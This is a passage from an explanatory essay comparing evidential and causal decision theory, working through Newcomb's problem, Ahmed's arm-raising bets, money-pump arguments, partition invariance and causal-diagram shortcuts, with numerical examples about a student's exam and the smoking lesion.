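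Greene also objects to using the argument to support EDT, on the grounds that EDT's success doesn't generalise. When both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal reasoners alike take both and tend to end up poor. People who follow some third theory and leave the $1,000 behind tend to get the million, so they could use the same argument against EDT.

Soares and Fallenstein give a case in which an evidential reasoner does worse than a causal one. An AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends a message demanding a smaller sum, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. Given the message, paying proves that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does not prevent a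 scandal. It only lets the researcher collect money from the agent whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. He would have no reason to write to a causal reasoner in the hope of being paid.

Greene explains the disagreement by comparing it to the design of an experiment. A decision theorist who asks what "does better" has to decide what to vary and what to hold fixed, and there are at least three options:

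| What varies | What is held fixed | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | The contents of the boxes | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Nothing that the act is evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The agent's decision theory | Whatever the theory can't affect | Take one | Take one |

The first row is CDT and the second is EDT. Greene prefers the third, which measures the causal effects of following a theory. He thinks it explains why many people want to take one box even when they can see the money. If he is right, the wealth argument is a poor one for EDT, because the argument's appeal comes from the thought that being a certain kind of agent causes one to become rich, and EDT doesn't judge acts by that standard.

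The wealth argument can take a form that includes a theory's computational demands. Greene says that idealised decision theory treats limited processing power and lack of time as distortions that an experimenter should remove. Non-idealised theory keeps them, so it compares decision theories for agents with particular abilities and a particular time limit. The usual argument about Newcomb's problem is idealised and leaves out computational demands. Even in non-idealised theory, these demands affect only which theory an agent does well to follow. An act has the same results however the agent selected it, so Greene concludes that the best act for a hurried agent is also the best act for an ideal one.

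### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed's cases challenge CDT more directly because they don't need a predictor. In the first, as Kment presents it, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and each option is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that she keeps her arm down.

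| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this, so EDT recommends keeping it down. But nothing she does now affects what happened yesterday or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability for P, p, in evaluating both acts. Raising her arm then has an expected value of 11p − 1 dollars, and keeping it down has an expected value of 11p − 10. CDT therefore recommends raising her arm, which is certain to lose her $1.

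This is also a counterexample to dominance. All three conditions hold and the top row is better in both columns, but two of the four outcomes can't happen. An agent who reasons by dominance gives weight to the $10 prize despite being certain that nobody who raises an arm can win it.

In the second case, an agent is highly confident that a proposed law L is true. L is deterministic, meaning that any two histories that obey it and match at one moment match at every moment. She can assert L or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true, so presumably she should assert it. But many causal decision theorists evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it, with the past held fixed. Suppose that if she asserted L, L would be true. Only one history is compatible with both L and that past, and in it she asserts L. So if she denied L, with the same past, L would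 be false and her denial would be true. Denying L is therefore at least as likely to produce a true statement as asserting it, however strong the evidence for L.

One response for CDT is to hold the laws fixed instead of the past when asking what would happen. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases. Kment replies with another bet on the agent's arm, this time with a proposition about the laws instead of the past, and the revised theory again recommends the losing side. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT by treating laws as a kind of predictor. This would make Ahmed's cases more like Newcomb's problem, where causal decision theorists already recommend the act that goes with less money. In 2021 Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed a third response, Selective Causal Decision Theory, which they hoped would handle Ahmed's cases and still recommend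 taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every version.

Kment proposes a hybrid of EDT and CDT. An agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, CDT on the opposite assumption, and average the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. This gives the right answer about the arm, but it departs from orthodox CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Someone who finds dominance compelling in those versions will think this departure outweighs the advantage.

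No premise in these cases is about how hard anything is to calculate. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the agent avoid the bet, because she doesn't know yesterday's state of the universe in enough detail to deduce what she will do.

### What the axioms prove

Both theories also follow from axioms about preference. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. Eells explains how preferences can reveal probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a book token and is offered two gambles. The first gives her the holiday if it rains and the book token otherwise, and the second gives her the holiday if it snows and the book token otherwise. If she prefers the first gamble, she must think rain more likely than snow.

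Some of the axioms must hold if the conclusion is true. For example, preferences must be transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. The other axioms are structural, and only ensure there are enough things to compare. For example, the mathematician Ethan Bolker's theorem, which underlies Jeffrey's version of EDT, assumes that every proposition other than a contradiction is implied by a more specific one. "It rains" is implied by "it rains and a coin lands heads", and so on without end.

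Such a theorem shows only that a person behaves as if he were maximising expected utility, not that he should maximise it using what he really believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person whose muddled bets on a coin fit a 60% probability of heads, although the evidence leads him to assign 40%. The theorem represents him as maximising expected utility with the 60% figure. In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences don't even determine a single probability function.

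The representation theorems don't favour either CDT or EDT. Brad Armendt proved one for CDT in 1986, and in 1999 James Joyce proved a general one that yields either theory, depending on how the probability of an outcome given an act is interpreted. Schwarz remarks that a preference relation suited to CDT would violate Bolker and Jeffrey's axioms but satisfy a different set. A causal decision theorist who learns that her preferences violate Jeffrey's axioms has therefore learned only that she isn't an evidential decision theorist. To use the theorem against her, someone would have to show that she ought to accept the axiom she violates.

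The axioms don't account for the computation needed to satisfy them. The structural axioms even require a separate preference about each of infinitely many propositions, which nobody has the time or memory to form.

### A sure loss for causal decision theorists

One traditional way to defend an axiom is to show that people who violate it will accept a set of deals that is certain to lose them money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses this kind of argument against CDT. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

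Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing money. The expected value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends not buying.

CDT uses the probabilities the buyer has before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. CDT therefore values buying that box at ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and recommends buying it. Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

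So far the loss is only an average, and the two theories disagree partly about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, but he knows he will follow CDT and buy a box, and he expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

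This goes further than the wealth argument because the buyer was free to walk away without losing anything. He therefore can't use the defense available to a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, who can say that the predictor left her nothing better to take.

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize, which answers the objection that she couldn't predict him well enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT values at least one box at ½ × $2.10, or $1.05, so the buyer still pays $1. On average he receives 0.45 × $2.10, or less than $0.95. Tossing a coin would protect him if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. However, orthodox CDT doesn't require him to toss one, and it advises against tossing if the seller can see him do so and empties the boxes in response.

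Schwarz has a better reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He argues that Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the wrong version of CDT. He thinks a choice should maximise expected utility relative to the agent's probabilities when she makes it. As the buyer becomes inclined towards the first box, he should become more confident that it is empty and that the second is full. If he is inclined to refuse, he should think that both are probably full. No choice is stable, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an evidential reasoner who walks away. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, had given a similar answer to Egan's earlier examples. He argued that the examples misapply CDT by making agents choose before they have processed all their information about what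 their acts would cause.

This reply doesn't make processing time relevant. Joyce's agent has to finish deliberating however long it takes, and a faster computer would only get her to the same state of indecision sooner.

The reply is less satisfying if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision ends. In that case Schwarz finds refusing intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, CDT doesn't recommend buying, but it also has no recommendation for predictable buyers, the ones Oesterheld and Conitzer care about.

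Schwarz also discusses a case by Dmitri Gallow in which indecision does not help. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle. A predictor has put $0 in the box he expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent holds A. If she is going to keep it, A probably contains $0 and B $100, so swapping would leave her $40 better off after the fee. If she is going to swap, A probably contains the debt and B $0, so swapping also leaves her $40 better off. CDT tells her to swap either way, and she ends up losing $60. An evidential reasoner keeps A and breaks even.

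Schwarz admits that this looks worse for CDT. He answers that the predictor treats the two agents differently, since the first box a causal reasoner takes usually contains a debt, while an evidential reasoner's usually doesn't. Causal decision theorists give the same answer about Newcomb's problem, and it will persuade much the same people here.

A different reply is that a losing series of choices needn't include an irrational one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is common to count a sequence of choices as rational if each choice in it is. EDT's recommendations also change over time when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the comparison but point out that, in that case, the agent sees what is in the boxes before the recommendation changes. Nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the buyer's change of mind.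 Tuesday's purchase is also a bad deal by itself, if one accepts the seller's way of valuing it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't refute taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a variant of CDT in which the buyer considers several probability distributions instead of one and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. For each box, there is a distribution on which it is probably empty, so the buyer buys neither. This variant still respects dominance and recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

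The premises include the seller's ability to predict the buyer, but nothing about the buyer's time or memory. If the buyer had unlimited computing power, the seller might be unable to simulate his reasoning, but she could still predict him better than chance if she knew his habits.

### Ahmed's appeal to economy

Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, also makes a different kind of argument, which appeals to economy. Weirich (2015), in a review with the same title, describes the dispute as being about whether rational choice aims at good effects or good news. Ahmed thinks good news is enough. CDT also asks agents to consider causal relations, and he holds that EDT, as the more economical theory, is preferable unless considering them leads to better advice.

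Ahmed's starting point, that EDT is "economical", is a claim about simplicity, and it would still hold if computation took no effort. The argument doesn't need EDT to be easier to use, and Schwarz disputes that it is. In his comments on the book's opening chapters, he calls the comparison of computing effort a tie, because one could formulate CDT just as neatly, and evidential expected utilities would then require the probabilities of very detailed propositions. He still accepts that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts this in its favour.

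Even the claim that EDT is simpler than CDT is open to question. EDT doesn't use causation, but its formula divides by the probability of the agent's own act. Isaac Levi denied that agents can assign such probabilities while deliberating. Joyce thinks they can, but points out that CDT doesn't need these probabilities. CDT is therefore not just EDT with an added concept.

The argument depends mostly on the condition that CDT must not give better advice, which is a matter of correctness. If the dominance argument is sound, CDT does give better advice and its extra concept is worth having. If Ahmed is right about the agent's arm, EDT gives better advice and would be preferable even if it were the more complicated theory. Economy matters only if these arguments don't show that either theory gives better advice. Ahmed himself claims that EDT is better, arguing in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021)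 that thinking about what one's decisions reveal makes for better decisions.

Simplicity matters more in Eells's version of the argument. He thought that EDT and CDT give the same advice in every case, including Newcomb's problem, where he believed that both recommend taking both boxes. Neither theory would then give better advice, but EDT might be preferable because it uses fewer concepts. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that even where EDT makes the right recommendation, it doesn't do so for the right reasons. If so, CDT could better explain why an act is rational, even though EDT is simpler and recommends the same act.

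## Simplifications proved to leave the ranking of acts unchanged

Some shortcuts are proved to rank acts in the same order as the full calculation. Anyone who accepts the full calculation can use these shortcuts for convenience without losing accuracy. Such shortcuts help in choosing between EDT and CDT only if one theory has shortcuts that the other lacks.

The student's decision whether to study for her exam is a good test, because the numbers are small enough to work through by hand. Suppose this time that she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. Passing is worth 10 to her and studying costs her 2, which gives these utilities:

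| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

The quickest calculation uses the same probability of passing, p, whether or not she studies. Studying then scores 10p − 2 and not studying scores 10p, which is higher by 2 for every value of p. As before, the mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

EDT uses Jeffrey's formula, which has a different probability of passing for each act. Studying scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

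Lewis's causal formula gives the same figures by summing over causal hypotheses, which he calls dependency hypotheses. She assigns probability 0.3 to passing either way, 0.6 to passing only if she studies, and 0.1 to failing either way. Studying scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. The theories agree because studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it helps her pass.

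### Why any partition works for Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey's formula has a property called partition invariance, which means that an act gets the same value however one divides the possibilities into states. The proof is short. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the definition it starts from. Take the possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and let V(W) be how much the agent values world W. The value of an act is the average over worlds, weighted by their probability given the act:

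V(A) = Σ P(W | A) × V(W)

Now sort the worlds into any set of states, so that each world belongs to exactly one. If W belongs to state S, then P(W | A) equals P(S | A) × P(W | A & S). Adding up the worlds one state at a time gives:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A & S)

Each world still counts once, with the same weight. Similarly, a school can find its pupils' average height by averaging each class and weighting the classes by size, no matter how it divided the pupils into classes.

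The student could use her result in a mock exam as the state. Suppose she does well in the mock with probability 0.8 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she studies, she is certain to pass after a good mock and has a 0.5 chance after a bad one. If she doesn't study, those chances are 0.7 and 0.2. Studying is worth 8 with a good mock and 3 with a bad one, so it is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 overall. Not studying is worth 7 with a good mock and 2 with a bad one, so it is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 overall.

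These states depend on whether she studies, and they don't determine whether she passes. Neither fact is a problem, because the utility of each combination of act and mock result is already an average over passing and failing.

### Causal formulas with the same property

Lewis's formula is not partition invariant, which is why he allowed only dependency hypotheses as states. If one uses "pass" and "fail" as the states, his formula gives the faulty calculation that favoured not studying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis noticed a more extreme failure, in which every act gets the same score because each state contains only worlds that the agent values equally. For example, if the student cared only about passing, both acts would score ten times her overall probability of passing, so by this formula she would have no reason to study.

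The encyclopedia calls partition invariance vital. Without it, two accurate descriptions of the same problem can give different answers about which act maximises expected utility. EDT is partition invariant, but so are several causal formulas, so this property doesn't favour EDT over them.

The simplest repair to CDT is to weight each state by the probability that it would hold if the agent performed the act. This works for any states that, together with the act, determine everything she cares about. In Newcomb's problem, it fixes the problem with using the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Let p be the probability that the predictor forecast one box. If the agent took one box, the prediction would be right with probability p, so taking one box scores p × $1,000,000. If she took both, the prediction would be wrong with probability p, so taking both scores p ×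 $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. Taking both therefore scores $1,000 more, which is the usual causal answer.

Joyce's formula works even for states that leave something open, such as the mock exam result. It uses a technique called imaging, which moves the probability of worlds where the agent doesn't perform an act to nearby worlds where she does. Causal relations determine where the probability goes.

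Suppose the student thinks she is as likely to study as not, and that her choice is no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true. She assigns a probability of 0.45 to studying and passing, 0.05 to studying and failing, 0.15 to passing without studying, and 0.35 to failing without studying. To image on studying, she moves the 0.15 to studying and passing, since she would also have passed if she had studied. Of the 0.35, she moves 0.3 to studying and passing, for the cases in which she would have passed if she had studied, and the remaining 0.05 to studying and failing. Passing now has a probability of 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.9, which gives studying its score of 7.

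Imaging produces an ordinary probability function over worlds, so the proof that Jeffrey's formula is partition invariant also applies to Joyce's, with imaged probabilities replacing conditional ones. Partition invariance therefore gives no reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

Sobel found another invariant formula, which keeps fixed probabilities for the states and changes the utilities. It even rescues the pass and fail table. The student's overall probability of passing is 0.6. For studying and failing, Sobel asks how well off she would be if she studied, given that she is in fact going to fail. Of the 0.4 probability of failing, 0.3 comes from cases in which she doesn't study but would have passed if she had. So, given that she will fail, studying would have given her a 75% chance of passing, and the entry is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−2) = 5.5. Working out the other entries in the same way gives:

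| | Pass (0.6) | Fail (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 5.5 |
| Don't study | 5 | 0 |

Studying scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 7 and not studying scores 0.6 × 5 = 3. These scores are correct, but calculating them this way saves her no work, because she needed the dependency hypotheses to find the 5.5 and the 5. An invariant formula protects people from choosing the wrong states, but it doesn't necessarily make the calculation easier.

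The causal formulas also agree with each other only under certain conditions, which Gallow sets out. The oldest, proposed by Robert Stalnaker and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that it would result if the agent performed the act. This formula matches Lewis's if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, each outcome settles everything the agent cares about, and each outcome consists of an act combined with a state.

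Gallow shows what can go wrong if the first condition fails. A bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the old formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis's formula uses the coin's chances instead and gives the bet a value of −$99.50.

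Sometimes even the chances may not exist. Joyce thinks there is no fact about the chance that an extra child you never have would grow up to be a dentist. This is one reason he prefers imaging, which doesn't require such a chance to exist in every case.

### A hundred probabilities or ten billion hypotheses

Now suppose the student has ten revision plans to choose from, the exam has ten possible grades, and she cares only about her grade and the cost of each plan. Jeffrey's formula requires the probability of each grade given each plan, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 probabilities.

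For Lewis's formula, she needs hypotheses about what grade every plan would earn. One hypothesis might be that the first plan would earn the top grade, the second plan the third-highest, and so on. With ten possible grades for each of ten plans, there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, hypotheses. If she spent one second on each, she would need more than 300 years. An eleventh plan would add ten numbers to Jeffrey's calculation but increase the number of hypotheses to 100 billion.

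A causal decision theorist can use the interventional probabilities P(grade | do(plan)), and there are only 100 of those too, so we shouldn't conclude that EDT is 100 million times easier to use than CDT.

These numbers are enough to choose a plan because a plan's score depends only on how likely each grade would be under that plan. The dependency hypotheses also specify what the other plans would have earned in the same circumstances, which doesn't affect the score. In the original problem, the student could change her probabilities to 0.27 for passing either way, 0.63 for passing only if she studies, 0.03 for passing only if she doesn't, and 0.07 for failing either way. She would still have a 0.9 chance of passing if she studied and a 0.3 chance if she didn't, so the scores would still be 7 and 3.

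The figure of 10 billion also assumes that each plan would definitely lead to one particular grade. Lewis allowed hypotheses about chances instead. If exam results are partly a matter of luck and the student is sure what the chances are, she needs only one hypothesis, which gives the chance of each grade under each plan. If she is unsure of the chances, she may again need a great many. But Gallow proves, roughly, that if a set of hypotheses already fixes the chances of all outcomes under each act, and her probabilities follow those chances, splitting the hypotheses more finely won't change any act's score.

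Tractability here depends on how the theory is formulated, not on the theory itself. Someone who finds Lewis's calculation too long can switch to interventional probabilities without changing her view of what makes a choice rational. The count also leaves out the work of estimating the probabilities, so a formulation that needs a hundred of them is little use to a student who can't estimate them.

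In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz says that EDT allows a way of computing expected utility that is "often simpler and more intuitive" than the traditional one. The traditional method requires states that are independent of the acts, and these can be hard to find. "Pass" and "fail" don't qualify, for example, but Jeffrey's formula can use them as they are. This is a fair comparison of two methods of calculation, but it doesn't show that EDT is simpler to compute with than causal decision theory, because Schwarz's causal formula without states has just as few terms as Jeffrey's.

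EDT has a small advantage because the proof that Jeffrey's formula works for any partition uses only his definition of value and the rules of probability. Schwarz warns that his two causal formulas aren't obviously equivalent, and that proving their equivalence would require saying more about causal independence and about what it means to suppose that one performs an act. A causal decision theorist therefore has more to check before replacing one formula with another, though someone only has to check it once.

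### Small worlds

All these calculations leave out nearly everything in the student's life. The statistician Leonard Savage called a simplified description like hers a small world, and the full description, which includes everything she cares about, the grand world. He thought it would be ridiculous to require people to plan their whole lives before making any choice, so in practice everyone has to decide using small worlds.

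A small world can give the wrong answer. Suppose the student values passing mainly because it gets her a scholarship interview the next morning, and she will be too tired to do well at the interview if she studies all night. Passing after studying might then be worth 4 instead of 10. Studying would score 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, less than the 3 she gets for not studying.

Partition invariance ensures that a small table agrees with a large one if each entry in the small table is the correct average of the possibilities it covers. It doesn't prevent the student's error. She wrote 8 for studying and passing when the correct average was 2, and no choice of formula would have revealed the mistake.

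Joyce's condition for trusting a small-world decision is that the agent can reasonably expect to make the same choice in the grand-world problem. The student could meet this condition if she had thought about what passing leads to and found nothing that depends on how she spends the night before. She needn't believe that her figures are exact, since lowering the value of passing from 10 to 9 wouldn't change her choice.

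Under this condition, a shortcut is legitimate because the agent expects it to give the right answer, not just because it is quick. But her expectation isn't a proof. To be certain that she would choose the same act in the grand world, she would have to do the calculation she wanted to avoid, so she has to rely on experience of what usually matters. Evidential and causal decision theorists can both use the condition, though they will disagree about what makes a grand-world choice correct.

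According to Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also thought that small worlds were a problem for Lewis's formula in particular. Lewis required dependency hypotheses to be maximally specific, and "she passes only if she studies" isn't specific enough if the student also cares about the interview. Stern proposes a variant of Lewis's theory that uses causal models and can be applied to small worlds. A causal diagram contains only the variables someone puts in it, so the student can draw one with only studying and passing. She still has to judge whether the interview belongs in the diagram.

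### Weirich's argument for ignoring what an act can't change

Weirich (2015), in *Models of Decision-Making*, tries to justify simplified choices by proving that they are safe. He starts by noting that classical decision theory evaluates entire worlds, specified to include everything the agent cares about, which takes far more computation than ordinary people can manage. For example, someone who cares about twenty things, each of which she may or may not get, has to consider 2²⁰ worlds, or more than a million.

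His solution depends on separability. One part of an option is separable from the rest if its value stays the same however the rest turns out. If all the parts are separable, an agent can evaluate them one at a time and add up the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which an agent cares only about health, worth 4, and wisdom, worth 8. An act is equally likely to give her both, health alone, wisdom alone or neither, which are worth 12, 4, 8 and 0, so its expected utility is 6. Since the act gives her an even chance of each good, she could instead calculate 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8, which is also 6. This reduces the sum from four terms to two, and with twenty goods it would reduce it from more than a million terms to twenty. The shortcut works only if the utilities of the goods add.

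An agent can save more work by leaving out anything that her choice can't change. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, proves that this preserves the ranking, as part of a model that drops the usual assumption of unlimited, effortless deliberation. Following Gibbard and Harper, he defines an option's consequences as the events that would occur if the agent took it and that she could prevent by taking another option. Studying, for example, is a consequence of itself, so its drawbacks still count.

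The proof has two steps. First, the value of an option's world is the value of the option's consequences plus the value of everything else in that world. This relies on what Weirich calls basic intrinsic desires, which don't rest on any other intrinsic desire. He holds that satisfying one of these has the same value whatever else happens, so the values add. Second, everything besides the consequences is the same for all the options, by the definition of a consequence. Leaving it out therefore subtracts the same amount from every option's score.

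Suppose the student would also value a talent for music at 20. Her genes have already determined whether she has it, but she has never touched an instrument and thinks the probability is 0.4. The possibility therefore adds 8 to each score, giving 15 for studying and 11 for not studying. If she leaves music out, the scores are 7 and 3, so studying still scores 4 higher.

One objection is that the past can affect how much a consequence is worth. Weirich imagines wanting to be the first king of Antarctica. Becoming king satisfies that desire only if nobody has been king before, so its value doesn't seem separable from the past. He replies that becoming the first king is itself a consequence of taking the throne, and that its value only has to stay the same across the pasts compatible with it. The proof then still holds, but the simplification is less useful, since the agent has to consult the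 past to identify the consequences before she can ignore the past in evaluating them.

Risk raises a similar difficulty. According to the encyclopedia, someone who dislikes taking risks has to count the risk itself as part of each possible outcome of a risky act. If she considered only what she might win or lose, she would leave out something she cares about.

Weirich acknowledges that his justification assumes CDT. The assumption matters when the agent is uncertain and has to average over the worlds an option might lead to. Weirich weights each world by the probability that it would come about if the agent took the option. Facts she can't influence then have the same probability for every option, so they drop out of the comparison.

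Factors that an act doesn't affect don't always drop out for an evidential reasoner. Suppose musical students rarely study, so the probability that the student is musical is 0.2 if she studies and 0.6 if she doesn't. According to EDT, studying is worth 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 11 and not studying is worth 3 + 0.6 × 20 = 15. Leaving out music would reverse this ranking. CDT still gives 15 for studying and 11 for not studying, so a causal reasoner can safely ignore music.

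This case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and defenders of EDT can try the tickle defence here too. Weirich's proof can't settle the dispute over which ranking is correct, because it shows only that the shortcut preserves CDT's ranking.

Evidential decision theorists can prove a similar result. They can leave out anything whose probability is the same given each act, if the values add. This covers most of the past in most decisions, and would include the student's musical talent if it were uncorrelated with studying. They can also remove the causes of their decision from the model, under conditions that need their own defence.

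CDT's rule is probably easier to apply. A causal reasoner can dismiss the whole past at once, whereas an evidential reasoner first has to check whether her choice is evidence about any part of it she cares about. But this won't persuade an evidential decision theorist to change theories, because she thinks the facts the causal reasoner dismisses may include a good reason to choose differently.

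## Causal diagrams as a shortcut for an evidential reasoner

An evidential reasoner could save a lot of work if she could ignore the causes of her own decision, as a causal reasoner does. In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that she usually can. He was answering a common complaint that good decisions depend on telling causation from correlation, and that EDT has no place for causation. He argued that an evidential reasoner who takes account of everything she knows will normally choose the act that CDT recommends, so she can use CDT's calculation to find it. If he is right, people can use causal diagrams for their convenience without accepting CDT.

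### Christiano's argument

The argument starts from the fact that a causal diagram implies a pattern of correlations. If the smoking lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, its diagram is:

smoking ← desire ← lesion → cancer

Smokers get cancer more often in this population, but among people with the desire to smoke, those who smoke get cancer no more often than those who don't. Every causal diagram implies independences of this kind, and Christiano assumes that the agent's beliefs respect all those implied by a particular diagram. The agent doesn't have to think the arrows represent anything beyond these statistical facts, since Christiano holds that nothing else about causation matters to a decision.

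He also assumes that she conditions on every input to her decision, meaning every variable with an arrow pointing directly into her act, such as her observations and desires. In the smoking diagram, the desire is the only input.

Conditioning and intervening then agree. A diagram gives each complete possibility a probability by multiplying one factor for each variable, which is that variable's probability given its direct causes. If X is the act and Z stands for the inputs, the factor for the act is P(X | Z). An intervention deletes this factor. Conditioning keeps it, but once we have fixed the act and the inputs, it is a single number that multiplies every remaining possibility. It therefore cancels out when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. So for any outcome Y:

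P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | do(X), Z)

The agent can now remove everything upstream of her act from the diagram, because none of it affects how her possible acts compare. She can then use CDT to get EDT's answer with less computation.

### The smoking lesion in numbers

Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. The desire to smoke has probability 0.9 in people with the lesion and 0.1 in everyone else. People with the desire smoke with probability 0.95, and people without it with probability 0.05. Cancer has probability 0.8 with the lesion and 0.01 without it. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer is worth −1000.

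If she ignores her desire, smoking is strong evidence of the lesion. People with the lesion smoke with probability 0.86 and people without it with probability 0.14. Her probability for the lesion is therefore 0.172/0.284, about 0.61, if she smokes, and 0.028/0.716, about 0.04, if she doesn't. If she takes her desire into account, her probability for the lesion is 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, whether or not she smokes.

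| | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, ignoring the desire | 0.488 | 0.041 | −478 | −41 |
| EDT, given the desire | 0.557 | 0.557 | −547 | −557 |
| CDT, without knowing the desire | 0.168 | 0.168 | −158 | −168 |

EDT recommends abstaining in the top row and smoking in the middle row. CDT recommends smoking even if she has no idea whether she has the desire. CDT calculates her probability of cancer as 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01, which uses three of the seven probabilities in the story, whereas calculating the top row requires all seven.

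The causal shortcut gives the right difference between the two acts, which is 10, but 0.168 is the wrong probability of cancer for someone who can feel the desire. The error would matter if she could also take a drug that prevents the cancer but has side effects as bad for her as losing 300. At a probability of 0.168, the drug saves her 168 on average, so she should refuse it. At 0.557, it saves her 557 on average, so she should take it. She therefore has to work out what her desire implies about the lesion before she deletes the desire from the diagram. CDT requires this too, because it also uses the agent's current probabilities. The shortcut spares her only the work of modelling how the desire leads to smoking.

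### Motives the agent can't inspect

Conditioning on the desire is the tickle defence. It is easy to accept when the agent feels a craving, but Eells wanted a version for people who feel nothing in particular. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that a common cause can get a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice. An agent who believes this and knows her own beliefs and desires (knowledge called a metatickle) already has all the evidence about the common cause that her act could give her. Eells therefore thought that EDT recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

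Lewis, Joyce, Ahmed and others have criticised the assumptions behind this. Huttegger adds that Eells and Jeffrey, who had a similar idea, were vague about how deliberation produces the beliefs and desires on which the agent finally acts. Skyrms showed that even if we grant their assumptions, the kind of deliberation they had in mind doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger proposes another model of deliberation, in which the theories agree more widely and conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective. He admits that real deliberation takes effort, but sets this aside because he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories. We can't set it aside if the point is to save effort, because an agent who must examine herself at length before she may use the quick calculation hasn't saved much.

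Some agents can't find out what their motives are. Suppose our smoker can't tell whether she has the desire. Smoking would come out 10 ahead if she knew she had it, and also if she knew she didn't, but EDT doesn't let her conclude from this that she should smoke now. Likewise, it doesn't tell her to take both of Newcomb's boxes merely because she would take both if she could see inside. She calculates that smoking is worth −478 and abstaining −41. A commenter on Christiano's post made the general point that the causal method ignores any connection that runs through the inputs, and an agent who doesn't know the values of those inputs has no real reason to ignore it. The commenter called Christiano's treatment of this "wrong or at least badly incomplete", but thought his main point about normal cases still held.

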